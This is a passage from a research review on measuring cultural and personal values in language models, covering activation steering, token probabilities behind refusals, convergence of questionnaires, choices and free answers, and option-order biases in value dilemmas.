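Only the question about homosexuality passed both tests. The result for trust is significant, but in the wrong direction. Unless the scoring is reversed, people who said that most others can be trusted chose the trusting option less often, so it is safer to count five successes than six. The researchers attribute some of the failures to the content of the scenarios. Those about happiness, for example, set happiness against duty, while the survey question measures how happy people are. The sample is small and from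 one country, so it can't show whether the scenarios distinguish Vietnamese people from Danes. Still, few researchers studying value dilemmas give the same people both kinds of question.

### Direct questions compared with scenarios

Dang, Kieu and Masud tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B and compared them with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They randomized which value was option A in each scenario. They then averaged P for each survey question and converted the average to that question's answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, an average of 0.73 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.73, or about 7.6.

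Like CDEval's comparison with Hofstede scores, this conversion treats an average opinion and the frequency of choosing an option as the same quantity. Someone who rates abortion 6 out of 10 might pick the permissive option every time. The map can therefore show that one model leans further than another, but a model's distance from India on the map is hard to interpret.

When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, all three models fell in the secular, self-expressive part of the map. Llama refused 10% of the questions when told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% when given a longer profile of that person. Qwen answered every question, but 40% of its answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. In the scenarios, all three models' answers were even more secular and self-expressive. Without a country prompt, the models were closest to Denmark, though Llama was almost as close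 to Vietnam.

In *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Dang and Masud (2026) wrote that token probabilities "bypass surface-level alignment". Their comparison can't establish this, because either the scenarios or the change in scoring could have caused the shift. They scored written answers for the direct questions but token probabilities for the scenarios. The formula also can't produce a refusal or a middle answer, so the absence of both is not a finding about the models. A fuller comparison would also score token probabilities for the direct questions and written answers for the scenarios.

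The longer profiles were supposed to summarise each country's typical survey answers, but they describe the Danish character as "Not very happy" and the Mexican one as "Not at all happy". Danes and Mexicans usually report being happy in surveys, so the researchers probably read the happiness scale backwards. Results that depend on these profiles need some caution.

### Pushing a model along a cultural axis

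Activation steering, which Xu and colleagues also used with C-Voices, changes a model's answers without retraining it. Dang, Kieu and Masud used it as follows:

1. Give the model a situation followed by the option for one pole, such as Lena taking the city job, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Repeat this with the opposite option, and subtract the second set of activations from the first.
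3. Average these differences over many training scenarios. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. Give the model a new scenario, and replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
5. Calculate P again to see how far the choice has moved.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, although real layers have thousands. If v is (0.4, −0.2) and α is 0.5, adding αv changes activations of (0.6, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). A negative α pushes the activations toward the opposite pole.

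The researchers tried steering at every layer and kept the four where it had the strongest and most consistent effect. In Qwen, these were layers 16 to 19 of 36. When they combined steering with a country profile, they chose for each country the α that brought the model closest to that country's survey position on part of the training set. On the test scenarios, this combination reduced the distance between Qwen and Vietnam from 2.97 map units to 0.30. Llama's distance fell less, from 1.80 to 1.14.

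Because the researchers tuned the steering strength to reach that position, Qwen's result shows that they could control its answers, but not that it has an accurate picture of Vietnam. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 61% to 53% with one version of the combination.

A push along one cultural axis also moved the models along the other. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

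E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

If steering moves a model 1 unit toward self-expression and 0.8 units toward secular values, E is 0.8. An E of 0 would mean that the axes move independently. With steering alone, the average E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding a country profile reduced the average to 0.53 for Llama, but it stayed above 0.7 for Gemma and Qwen.

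Dang, Kieu and Masud point out that the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47, and suggest that the models' activations reflect this link. That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. Every question counts toward both map coordinates, so a change in the answers about trust can move a model on both axes. The steering vectors may also capture something both kinds of scenario share, such as a preference for the more permissive option. Either way, this method can't fully separate making a model more secular from making it more individualistic.

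### What a successful push shows

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats a consistent change in behaviour after steering a model along a direction in its activations as evidence that the direction can influence that behaviour. It is harder to show that the direction governs the model's choices without steering, because the behaviour may normally have other causes.

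*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many steering directions can produce equivalent behaviour, because large changes in activations can leave the output unaffected. Adding any such change to a steering vector that works gives another that works. A researcher therefore can't tell from the model's answers alone which direction the model normally uses, if it uses a single direction at all.

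The steering vector may also be unnaturally large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which used simple word tasks, the vectors were much larger than the changes that normally occur in the models' activations. The study therefore compared each vector with others of the same size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, three comparison vectors worked slightly better than the intended one, with effects of 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.54. A cultural steering study needs the same control to check whether an equally large vector in an unrelated direction would change the answers just as much.

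The word-task study also changed which labels the models had to use for their answers. The unedited models adapted, but the effect of steering did not reverse, as it should have if the vector had changed how the models understood the task. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that vectors made by contrasting answers depend on how those answers are arranged in the model's activations, so two vectors with the same label can point in different directions.

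Dang, Kieu and Masud built their vectors from the text of the options and randomised the letters, so a push toward "A" can't explain their results, though a push toward modern-sounding language could.

Two checks would make steering better evidence of a value. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works best when the differences from individual training examples point the same way, which researchers can measure before they rely on the averaged vector. They can also test a vector in different formats, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) does for Schwartz's ten values with the PVQ questionnaire, dilemmas and real user queries. A vector that raised tradition in all three would be less likely to depend on the wording of one test.

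The most direct check is to test whether the unmodified model's position along the direction predicts its choice, then remove the direction and see whether the choice changes. Prediction alone doesn't show that the direction affects the choice. Chetvergov and colleagues could predict models' choices from their activations, more accurately after the answer than before it, but they do not treat this as evidence of what caused the choices. A direction found in one model may also not apply to another. Didenko and colleagues note that Dang, Kieu and Masud did not test this.

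### Reading an answer behind a refusal

In *The Alignment Veto*, a study of values in the Middle East and North Africa, Zahraei and colleagues used token probabilities to examine answers that models declined to give. They took 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They either mentioned no identity, told the model to imagine being, for example, Egyptian, or asked how an average Egyptian would respond. They used each version in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

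When a model refused, they took the logits at the first token of its reply, kept only those for the valid answers, and converted them to probabilities. They then calculated the average rating these implied and compared it with the country's survey average:

score = 1 − |model's rating − survey average| / length of the scale

Suppose a model refuses to answer a question with answers from 1 to 4, but assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability-weighted average rating is 3.0. If the survey average is 2.4, the score is 1 − 0.6 / 3 = 0.8.

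The scores of 0.718 for refusals and 0.690 for freely given answers come from 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Refusals still scored higher than answers to the same question, by 0.025 (p = 0.025), but this gap disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Comparing the full spread of answers instead of the averages still showed higher scores for refusals on the wider set, though the difference was smaller than on the original 29. The effect therefore seems real but small, and strongest on the subjects that safety training targets.

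Zahraei and colleagues checked the method on questions that models had answered. The most probable option at the first token matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. This is reassuring, but a model about to refuse may be in a different state from one about to answer, and a true refusal has no written answer to check against.

Three people reviewed 500 replies that a model judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often after a disclaimer. These labelling errors don't explain the result, because the gap rose slightly, to 0.030, when the researchers excluded replies that were probably mislabelled.

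The order and form of the labels had a larger effect. In Tulu-3-8B, reversing the numbers attached to the answers changed the score for a sensitive question by 0.147 on average, and replacing the numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. Both shifts are several times the 0.025 gap. Averages over many questions and models can be informative, but Zahraei and colleagues warn against relying on the probabilities for any single question.

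They also tested whether the token probabilities when a model refused to answer matched opinion in the named country better than opinion in other countries. For most models, the match was only slightly better, if at all. Part of the information hidden by refusals may therefore be about opinion in the region generally, with little detail about individual countries such as Libya or Lebanon.

Two other results suggest that models refuse questions they could answer. Refusals on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6% when the English prompt asked about an average person instead of telling the model to be that person. The researchers could also raise or lower the refusal rate by changing the models' activations. However, matching a country's survey answers only shows what a model knows and doesn't show which values it favours.

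### Are probabilities more truthful than text?

A model's first-token probabilities can conflict with its text when the reply doesn't start with an option letter. If the reply is a single letter, the two can't really conflict, because the software draws the letter from those probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 questions about public issues to six models, each with the options in ten orders, and compared the most probable option at the first token with the answer in the full reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.3% for Llama-2-70B. Many of the differences came from refusals, but a reply can also open with a word like "Sure" and choose later.

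The first token was also easy to influence. When the instructions included a sample reply that ended "Answer: C", C became Llama-2-70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a different instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options. In five of the six models, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers when the options changed places.

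These models are old, and the mismatch does not always occur. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods agreed about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions for OLMo-2, before and after instruction tuning. Researchers can check for a mismatch in their own models by comparing the probabilities with a sample of full replies. Reasoning models need a different approach, because their first token usually begins the reasoning and may reveal little about the final choice.

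Even perfect agreement would not make the probabilities a model's "true" values. They come from the same finished chatbot as the text, so later training has shaped them too. They also reflect any preference the model has for a particular letter, position or number. And if a model leans toward A but would almost always decline to choose, declining is as much a part of its behaviour as the lean. To find out what advice Lena would get, a researcher should read the reply, but the probabilities are more useful for finding out whether a model that refuses to choose still favours one option.

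Researchers don't have this choice for most closed models. Didenko and colleagues note that commercial services rarely reveal the probabilities of the options. The OpenAI services used in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so an option outside that list had no exact score. Researchers can ask a model to state a probability for each answer, as Daryani and colleagues did with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but the numbers it writes may not match its token probabilities. Steering requires access to the model's activations. The cultural steering results above come from models with only three or four billion parameters, and much larger models might respond differently.

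## Comparing several probes on the same models

If a model has stable value priorities, different measures of those priorities should agree. A model that ranks self-direction above conformity on a questionnaire should also tend to favor Lena going to the city, both when it picks an option and when it writes its own advice. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

Even two good measures won't agree perfectly, because noise in either one lowers the correlation between them:

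observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two tests reflect exactly the same priorities but each has a reliability of 0.7, their scores will correlate at about 0.7. If the scores correlate at only 0.4, correcting for unreliability gives a true correlation of about 0.57, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. Researchers can rarely make this correction because few of them report reliability.

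### The same situations in several formats

In the STONIC study, Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections: AIRiskDilemmas (3,000), DailyDilemmas (1,360), MoralChoice (680) and ValuePortrait (104). Each situation comes with two written responses, or five in ValuePortrait. The researchers tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 of them instruction-tuned (including Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 26B and GLM-4.7-Flash) and 15 of them base models. None has more than about 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. Each model did four tasks at temperature 0:

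1. **Rating.** It saw one response by itself and said how similar it was to its own thoughts, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
2. **Choice.** It saw two responses and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse. The researchers repeated each pair in the opposite order.
3. **Free answer.** It saw only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.
4. **Own answer.** It chose between its free answer and each written response, again in both orders.

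The models also filled in the PVQ-40 questionnaire.

To compare ratings with choices, the researchers gave a model 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other, and 0.5 when the ratings were tied. If ratings and choices were unrelated, the average score would be 0.5. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for this calculation, and all 17 scored above 0.5 in each of the four collections. Ten also passed every check the researchers had set in advance, with a median score of 0.73.

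Ratings also predicted choices in the other seven, with statistically significant results in the same direction. These seven must therefore have missed the remaining requirement, which was to give valid answers to at least 80% of the items in every collection. The 18 configurations without a score were mostly base models that didn't answer in the required format, so their missing scores are not evidence about their values.

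The score of 0.73 may also understate the link, because ties pull it toward 0.5. If 30% of the pairs were ties, a model would need to choose the higher-rated response in about 83% of the rest to reach 0.73.

### From single answers to value profiles

Predicting individual choices is easier than showing that a model has the same value priorities in every format. To compare priorities across formats, Chetvergov and colleagues used software to label the written responses and free answers with Schwartz's ten values. They then ranked the values for each model in each format and correlated the rankings.

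| Formats compared | Median correlation | Range | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 17 |
| Choice and free answer | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 23 |
| Rating and free answer | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 | 18 |
| PVQ-40 and free answer | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 | 14 |

With ten values, a single model's correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero. The typical correlations with free answers are below that, but the correlation between choices and free answers was positive in all 23 configurations.

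The average rankings show where the formats disagree. They come from different numbers of configurations, so small differences in rank mean little.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

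These models placed conformity just behind self-direction in their choices and ahead of it in their ratings and free answers. Their questionnaire answers alone, by contrast, would predict that they favour the city in Lena's dilemma by a wide margin. The only result that is nearly consistent across all four formats is that power matters little.

The high correlation between ratings and choices may not reflect stable values, because both profiles use the same written responses with the same value labels. If the software wrongly labels "join the shop" as security, the mistake affects both profiles in the same way and makes them look more alike. The free answers are new texts with new labels, so their similarity to the other profiles isn't inflated in this way.

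A stricter comparison gave a weaker result. The researchers checked whether the value profile of a model's ratings was more similar to that of its free answer for the same situation than to those of its free answers for different situations. The median advantage was only 0.07, on a scale where identical profiles score 1. A model's free answer about Lena would therefore match its ratings of her two options hardly better than its answer to an unrelated dilemma would.

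### Models prefer their own answers

When models chose between their own free answer and a written response, they picked their own far more often. The score is 1 if a model picks its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picks the written response in both, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. Among the 17 configurations that met the study's requirements, the median score was 0.79 and the lowest was 0.51.

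This is the largest effect in the study, and it suggests that a model's answers have something in common across formats, though not necessarily a value. In Lena's case, a model might write that she should take the job and help her father find someone for the shop. It would then probably prefer that compromise to either blunt option, however it weighs family duty. The model may also just prefer text in its own style. Chetvergov and colleagues found the preference even in models whose free answers had a different value profile from their other answers.

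### Which values does a text express?

The results for free-text answers depend heavily on the scoring method. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five methods on the same texts. Their main method extracts phrases that express values and uses a model called ValueLlama to classify each phrase as supporting or opposing a value. It found no value in 47% of the answers, while the other four methods found at least one value in 96% to 97% of them. FULCRA, a different scoring model, usually found several values, with the top two almost tied. ValueLlama and FULCRA each gave the same top value as a third scorer, DeBERTa, in only about a third of the answers.

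Three people then labelled 200 of the answers. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42), so the task is hard for people too. The researchers measured how well three of the methods separated the values that most labellers saw in an answer from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FULCRA scored 0.89 on the 91 answers it had processed, DeBERTa 0.78 and ValueLlama only 0.59. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ValueLlama, which judges whether an answer supports or opposes a value, because the test only covered whether the value was present. Still, ValueLlama produced the main correlations and agreed least with people, so noisy scoring may be one reason for the low correlations with free answers.

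The labels on the written responses are also doubtful. ValuePortrait labels each response using the questionnaire scores of people who endorsed it. These labels had almost no correlation with those from any of the five automatic methods, so a text can express security without especially appealing to people who value security.

### Why the researchers do not combine the scores

Chetvergov and colleagues decline to average the questionnaire, ratings, choices and free answers into a single profile. They give an example from GLM-4.7-Flash in which the user is apparently going through a divorce. The model gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but in the paired choices a different response won every time. The model's own answer was about seeing a lawyer, making a plan and regaining control. An average would not describe any of these three results, and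 it would change whenever a researcher added another free-text task or dropped the questionnaire.

The researchers would combine formats only if the profiles matched on the same situations, with enough usable answers in all four collections. No configuration met that standard, because ValueLlama returned no profile for so many answers that too few were usable. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the profiles differ. They treat these results as missing, not as zero agreement.

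They also looked for a common pattern in the models' activations. In instruction-tuned models, simple classifiers predicted choices with a median accuracy of 73% before the answer began and 77% after the model had written it, where chance was 50%. Classifiers for ratings and free answers also worked to some extent on situations from a different collection, but choice classifiers did worse than their baseline. If one general value priority governed the choices and had a simple form in the activations, the choice classifiers should have worked better on the other collection. A model can still choose consistently without such a pattern, so this is only weak evidence against stable values.

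### Questionnaires and choices in models and people

The gap between questionnaire answers and choices might be unique to language models, or people might show it too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of test to ten models and a group of Americans. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5.

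The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model each wrote ten actions, one for every Schwartz value. The researchers divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options each, producing 15,000 questions called VALACT-15K. A respondent's score for a value is the share of all their answers that went to it, minus the 10% expected by chance.

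Of the 55 people recruited, 47 passed the attention checks. Everyone completed the PVQ-40 and about 107 of the questions. The main correlations were:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire scores and models' choices | 0.32 |
| People's questionnaire scores and people's choices | 0.41 |
| Models' choices and people's choices, both averaged | 0.99 |
| Models' and people's questionnaire scores, both averaged | 0.91 |
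| Choices of any two models | 0.99 to 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that both models and people have a gap between knowing values and acting on them, and that the models' values have converged, whether their developers are American or Chinese. The models understood the options. When told to pick the action that best fitted a named value, four of them were right 89% of the time on average.

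But with only ten values, 0.32 and 0.41 are too imprecise to distinguish from each other or from zero. Testing several models adds little precision because their choices were almost identical. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

### Is the near-perfect agreement real?

People's profiles varied widely, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98 across the two tests. Part of the contrast with the models arises because each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five versions of the prompt. People were also inconsistent, giving the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated with the options in a different order.

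To see how much length matters, suppose that two respondents have exactly the same priorities, and that the true shares of the ten values differ with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Random error in which questions they get, and how they answer, would produce these results:

| Questions answered | Typical error in each value's share | Expected correlation between the two respondents |
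|---|---|---|
| 107 | 2.9 points | 0.66 |
| 15,000 | 0.24 points | 0.996 |

The 4-point figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows that two identical people could get quite different results on the short test. This effect can't easily explain strongly negative correlations, so the participants probably did differ in their values as well. A fairer comparison would score each model on its own random sample of 107 questions. Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so other researchers could do this.

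The match of 0.99 between the average person and the average model may also arise because some options are more attractive than others. In one question, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. She can use her position as a parent to insist that he consult her, or propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed. The first option presumably stands for power, but most people would prefer the meeting, including many who want more power in their lives. If the writer models usually made power sound overbearing and benevolence sound sensible, people and models would both avoid power for that reason.

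The correlations fit this explanation. People and models chose from the same set of options, and their choices correlated at 0.99. People's choices correlated with their own questionnaire scores at only 0.41, though the two should have matched much more closely if values had driven both tests.

This is an inference, because the researchers did not measure how attractive the options were. They could test it by asking people to rate how reasonable each action sounds, as Okada and colleagues asked models to do for personality statements, and then repeating the analysis on questions whose options have similar ratings.

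### Survey answers and ratings of actions

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked whether the weak link depends on how researchers extract a survey answer. They put 206 World Values Survey questions to ten instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral 7B, and some text-completion versions. They extracted answers in three ways:

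- **Token probability:** the probabilities of the option letters.
- **Written text:** the share of ten replies that chose each option.
- **Whole-option probability:** how likely the model found the full text, such as "A. Strongly agree".

The last method uses perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. An option's score is 1 divided by its perplexity, and the researchers rescale the scores to add up to 1. Perplexities of 2 and 3, for example, give scores of 0.50 and 0.33, which become 0.6 and 0.4.

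GPT-4-turbo then wrote ten situations for each question, each with two actions that represented opposite answers. In one situation for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or looks for a nearby assisted living facility. The models rated each action separately, and Shen and colleagues correlated these ratings with the probabilities from the survey questions.

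Most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, regardless of method. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B reached about 0.4 with written text, while some of the weaker models showed no correlation or a negative one. Whole-option probability gave the most stable survey answers, but Shen and colleagues point out that stability isn't enough, since a method that always gave every option the same score would be perfectly stable and measure nothing.

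Some of the weakness may come from the items themselves. Someone who loves their parents could choose either the spare room or the facility, depending on how much care the parents need. The models also rated the actions one at a time, so they could approve of both. GPT-4 checked whether the situations made sense, and the researchers did not read all of them.

### Comparing essays instead of options

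Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, raise the more basic objection that questionnaires and multiple-choice tests measure whether a model knows about values, since it only has to recognise a suitable answer. A model's own values should show up when it writes freely, because it then has to decide which considerations to mention.

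Their alternative, DOVE, compares essays by people and models on the same 824 topics, such as the role of money in people's lives. The researchers collected 15,213 texts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. GPT-5.2 extracts the values each text expresses and matches them to a list of value codes, such as "filial devotion". The researchers built this list automatically from about 10,700 human and model texts.

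The final score reflects how much the model's mix of values would have to change to match the human mix. Replacing a value with a similar one counts as a small change. If Korean writers often mention duty to parents, a model that mentions respect for elders instead would score better than one that mentions personal ambition.

Lee and colleagues compared DOVE with five other tests on 12 models from developers in the four countries. The five were the World Values Survey, CDEval, GlobalOpinionQA (multiple-choice opinion questions), NormAd (judgments of what is acceptable in a culture) and NaVAB (short answers about contested statements). They checked how well each test's scores agreed with those of the other tests and predicted success at detecting culturally harmful content.

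| Test | Average correlation with the other tests | Correlation with detecting harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| DOVE | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| CDEval | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| World Values Survey | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| NormAd | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| NaVAB | 0.04 | −0.21 |

Two tests that both measure how well models match Japanese values should rank the models similarly, but the column of correlations between tests shows no agreement, on average, among these six. DOVE's figure is the highest, and even that is close to zero.

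DOVE also made the best predictions, but with only 12 models, the difference between 0.32 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. The task also fits the argument poorly, because recognising hateful or offensive text depends largely on knowledge, which Lee and colleagues say a test of values should not measure. A better check would be whether DOVE predicts the advice models give to people like Lena.

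The essay format also does not seem to be enough on its own. DOVE's correlation fell to 0.05 without the value codes and to 0.13 with a simpler way of comparing the value mixes. Both are below the correlation for CDEval, a multiple-choice test. The best evidence for DOVE comes from steering gpt-oss-120b toward a particular culture. This raised the model's DOVE score for that culture by 5.6%, but changed its World Values Survey and CDEval scores by less than 1%. A good measure should respond to such a change, though NormAd responded almost as much, at 4.3%.

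### Three explanations for the disagreement

The tests could disagree because models have no stable values, because the tests measure different things, or because the scores are noisy. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Repeating one test with new items | Comparing different tests | Using longer tests and better scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable values | Choices are hard to predict | Little agreement | Little improvement |
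| Different things measured | Similar results each time | Little agreement, in people as well as models | Each test improves, but the gap remains |
| Noise | Results vary | Little agreement | Agreement rises substantially |

Noise clearly matters for free text. If ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and scored free answers had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation of 0.43 in the STONIC study would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.68. Weak preferences also add noise. Mahajan and colleagues got a closer match between stated and revealed rankings when they left out undecided answers to the direct questions.

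The same problem affects answers with no value labels. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked older Claude and GPT models about the highest yearly tax they would accept in nine scenarios. A Claude Haiku model's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. In a yes-or-no vote, however, it accepted $3,000 every time, even though the vote assumed a lower income. The model's answers were also 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

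But noise can't explain low correlations between very reliable tests. In the VALACT-15K study, different prompt wordings changed the models' scores by only 2.5% on the choices and 9.3% on the questionnaire, yet the two tests correlated at 0.32. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* provides stronger evidence, although it covers habits such as caution and wordiness, not cultural values. The models described themselves very consistently over 30 runs, but their descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with how 151 people rated their replies. Correcting for noise left the correlations for four of the five traits near zero. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

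**A lack of stable values** would explain why a model's free answers barely resemble its ratings of the same situation, but it fits less well with evidence that models choose predictably. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), four models had fairly stable priorities but described them poorly. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B chose between invented drugs, policies or software. Each option was low, medium or high on four qualities, such as a drug's safety and effectiveness. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality, and these weights correctly predicted 80% of its choices on new problems. But the quality a model named as most important was the one with the highest estimated weight only 61% of the time.

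Those problems were much simpler than Lena's, with the relevant qualities listed in a table. Models may have stable priorities when they are told what to consider, but not when they have to work it out. Assigning a clear role can also make results from different formats agree. When GPT-5.4 played 50 assigned characters in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), forced choices and ratings led to largely the same conclusions about how personality affects the way people manage their emotions. The role supplied priorities that the model might not have had by default.

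More capable models may also be more consistent. When Mahajan and colleagues let models decline to take a side on the direct questions, stated and revealed rankings matched more closely in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). But telling models their own stated ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably improve the match, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

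The evidence as a whole best fits the explanation that different tests measure different things. This would explain why tests can be reliable but unrelated to each other, and why there is a similar gap in people. It would also explain why the format of the test mattered more in VALACT-15K than whether a person or a model was answering. A questionnaire measures which general descriptions a respondent accepts, including any response bias. A forced choice also depends on how the options sound, and free advice depends on which considerations the respondent brings up.

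A model could still have stable tendencies under this explanation, but they may be narrower than the word "value" suggests. A model might reliably favour self-direction when giving career advice and conformity when rating behaviour at a family dinner. An average across the two settings would be stable but would not predict the model's responses in either one.

A better study could separate the explanations by splitting every test into two random halves. The correlation between the halves would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The study would also need answer options that are equally attractive and have a known link to people's values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does part of this by counting a response toward a value only if the response and the value correlate at 0.30 or higher in data from people. If the halves agreed closely but the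 tests still disagreed when using such options, neither noise nor badly written options could be the main cause.

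## How wording, option order, role and language change the results

Suppose a model gives the city job in Lena's dilemma a probability of 0.73 when it is option A, but only 0.31 when the options are swapped and it is option B. Option A then has a probability of 0.73 in the first order and 0.69 in the second. The city job's average probability across both orders is 0.52, so most of the apparent preference for self-direction was a preference for option A.

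Logits show how large each effect is. The city's logit exceeds the shop's by 0.99 in the first version and falls short of it by 0.80 in the second:

lean toward the city = (0.99 − 0.80) / 2 = 0.10

pull toward A = (0.99 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.90

The pull toward A is about nine times as strong as the lean toward the city.

Counterbalancing cancels the effect of option order by presenting the options in every order. With two options, this only requires asking each question twice. Ten options have more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers instead rotate the list until each option has appeared once in each position. Rahman and Salam balanced the ten answers in CCD-Bench in a similar way.

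Repeating the same prompt doesn't help. After 30 runs of the first version, the researcher would know the 0.73 to within about 0.16, and after 3,000 runs to within 0.016, but it would still be the wrong number. Agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that one prompt and model (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026).

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) used models to judge pairs of answers. When GPT-4 judged each pair six times in the same order, it agreed with people 60.9% of the time. Splitting the six judgments between both orders raised agreement slightly, to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, without requiring more judgments.

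### A letter or a place?

A model that prefers option A may be favoring the letter or whichever option comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two using knowledge questions and 20 models, all now old. The order of the options mattered a great deal. LLaMA-30B normally got 53% of the questions right, but 68% when the correct answer was always A and 41% when it was always D.

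The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that "C" might label the first option. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the imbalance between letters fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the imbalance fell to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause, although some other models also favored certain positions.

Telling the model about the problem doesn't solve it. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that they had shuffled the options, but this didn't help. Brucks and Toubia (2025) got the same result with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*.

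Option order is especially likely to affect answers to value dilemmas, because a good dilemma offers two options that are about equally attractive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studied economic choices by models including Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4 31B, found that order mattered most for such pairs. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting both orders as standard practice.

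### When the average hides the problem

Averaging a model's answers over both option orders can still mislead, because a model that always gives the same letter scores 0.5, as an undecided model does. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested nine models for this with 18 dilemmas in Korean and 20 answers in each order. They counted a dilemma as locked if a model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

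DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and GPT-5.5 on none. Some locks occur by chance. A model that picks at random has a 0.412 probability of choosing A in a majority of 20 answers, and the same probability of choosing B. The probability that it is locked, with the same majority letter in both orders, is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.34, or about six of the 18 dilemmas. Chance could easily produce Sonnet's nine locks, but not Opus's 11.

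How often Opus 4.8 was locked also depended on how the researchers accessed it. It was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the direct programming interface, and 22% with reasoning on. The last two figures are no higher than chance would explain. Opus refused to choose in 10% of its answers through the direct interface, but never through the command-line program. Adding a typical agent's background instructions to the direct interface eliminated the refusals and changed the choices, so the software around a model can affect its score on the same dilemmas.

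### Wording and answer format

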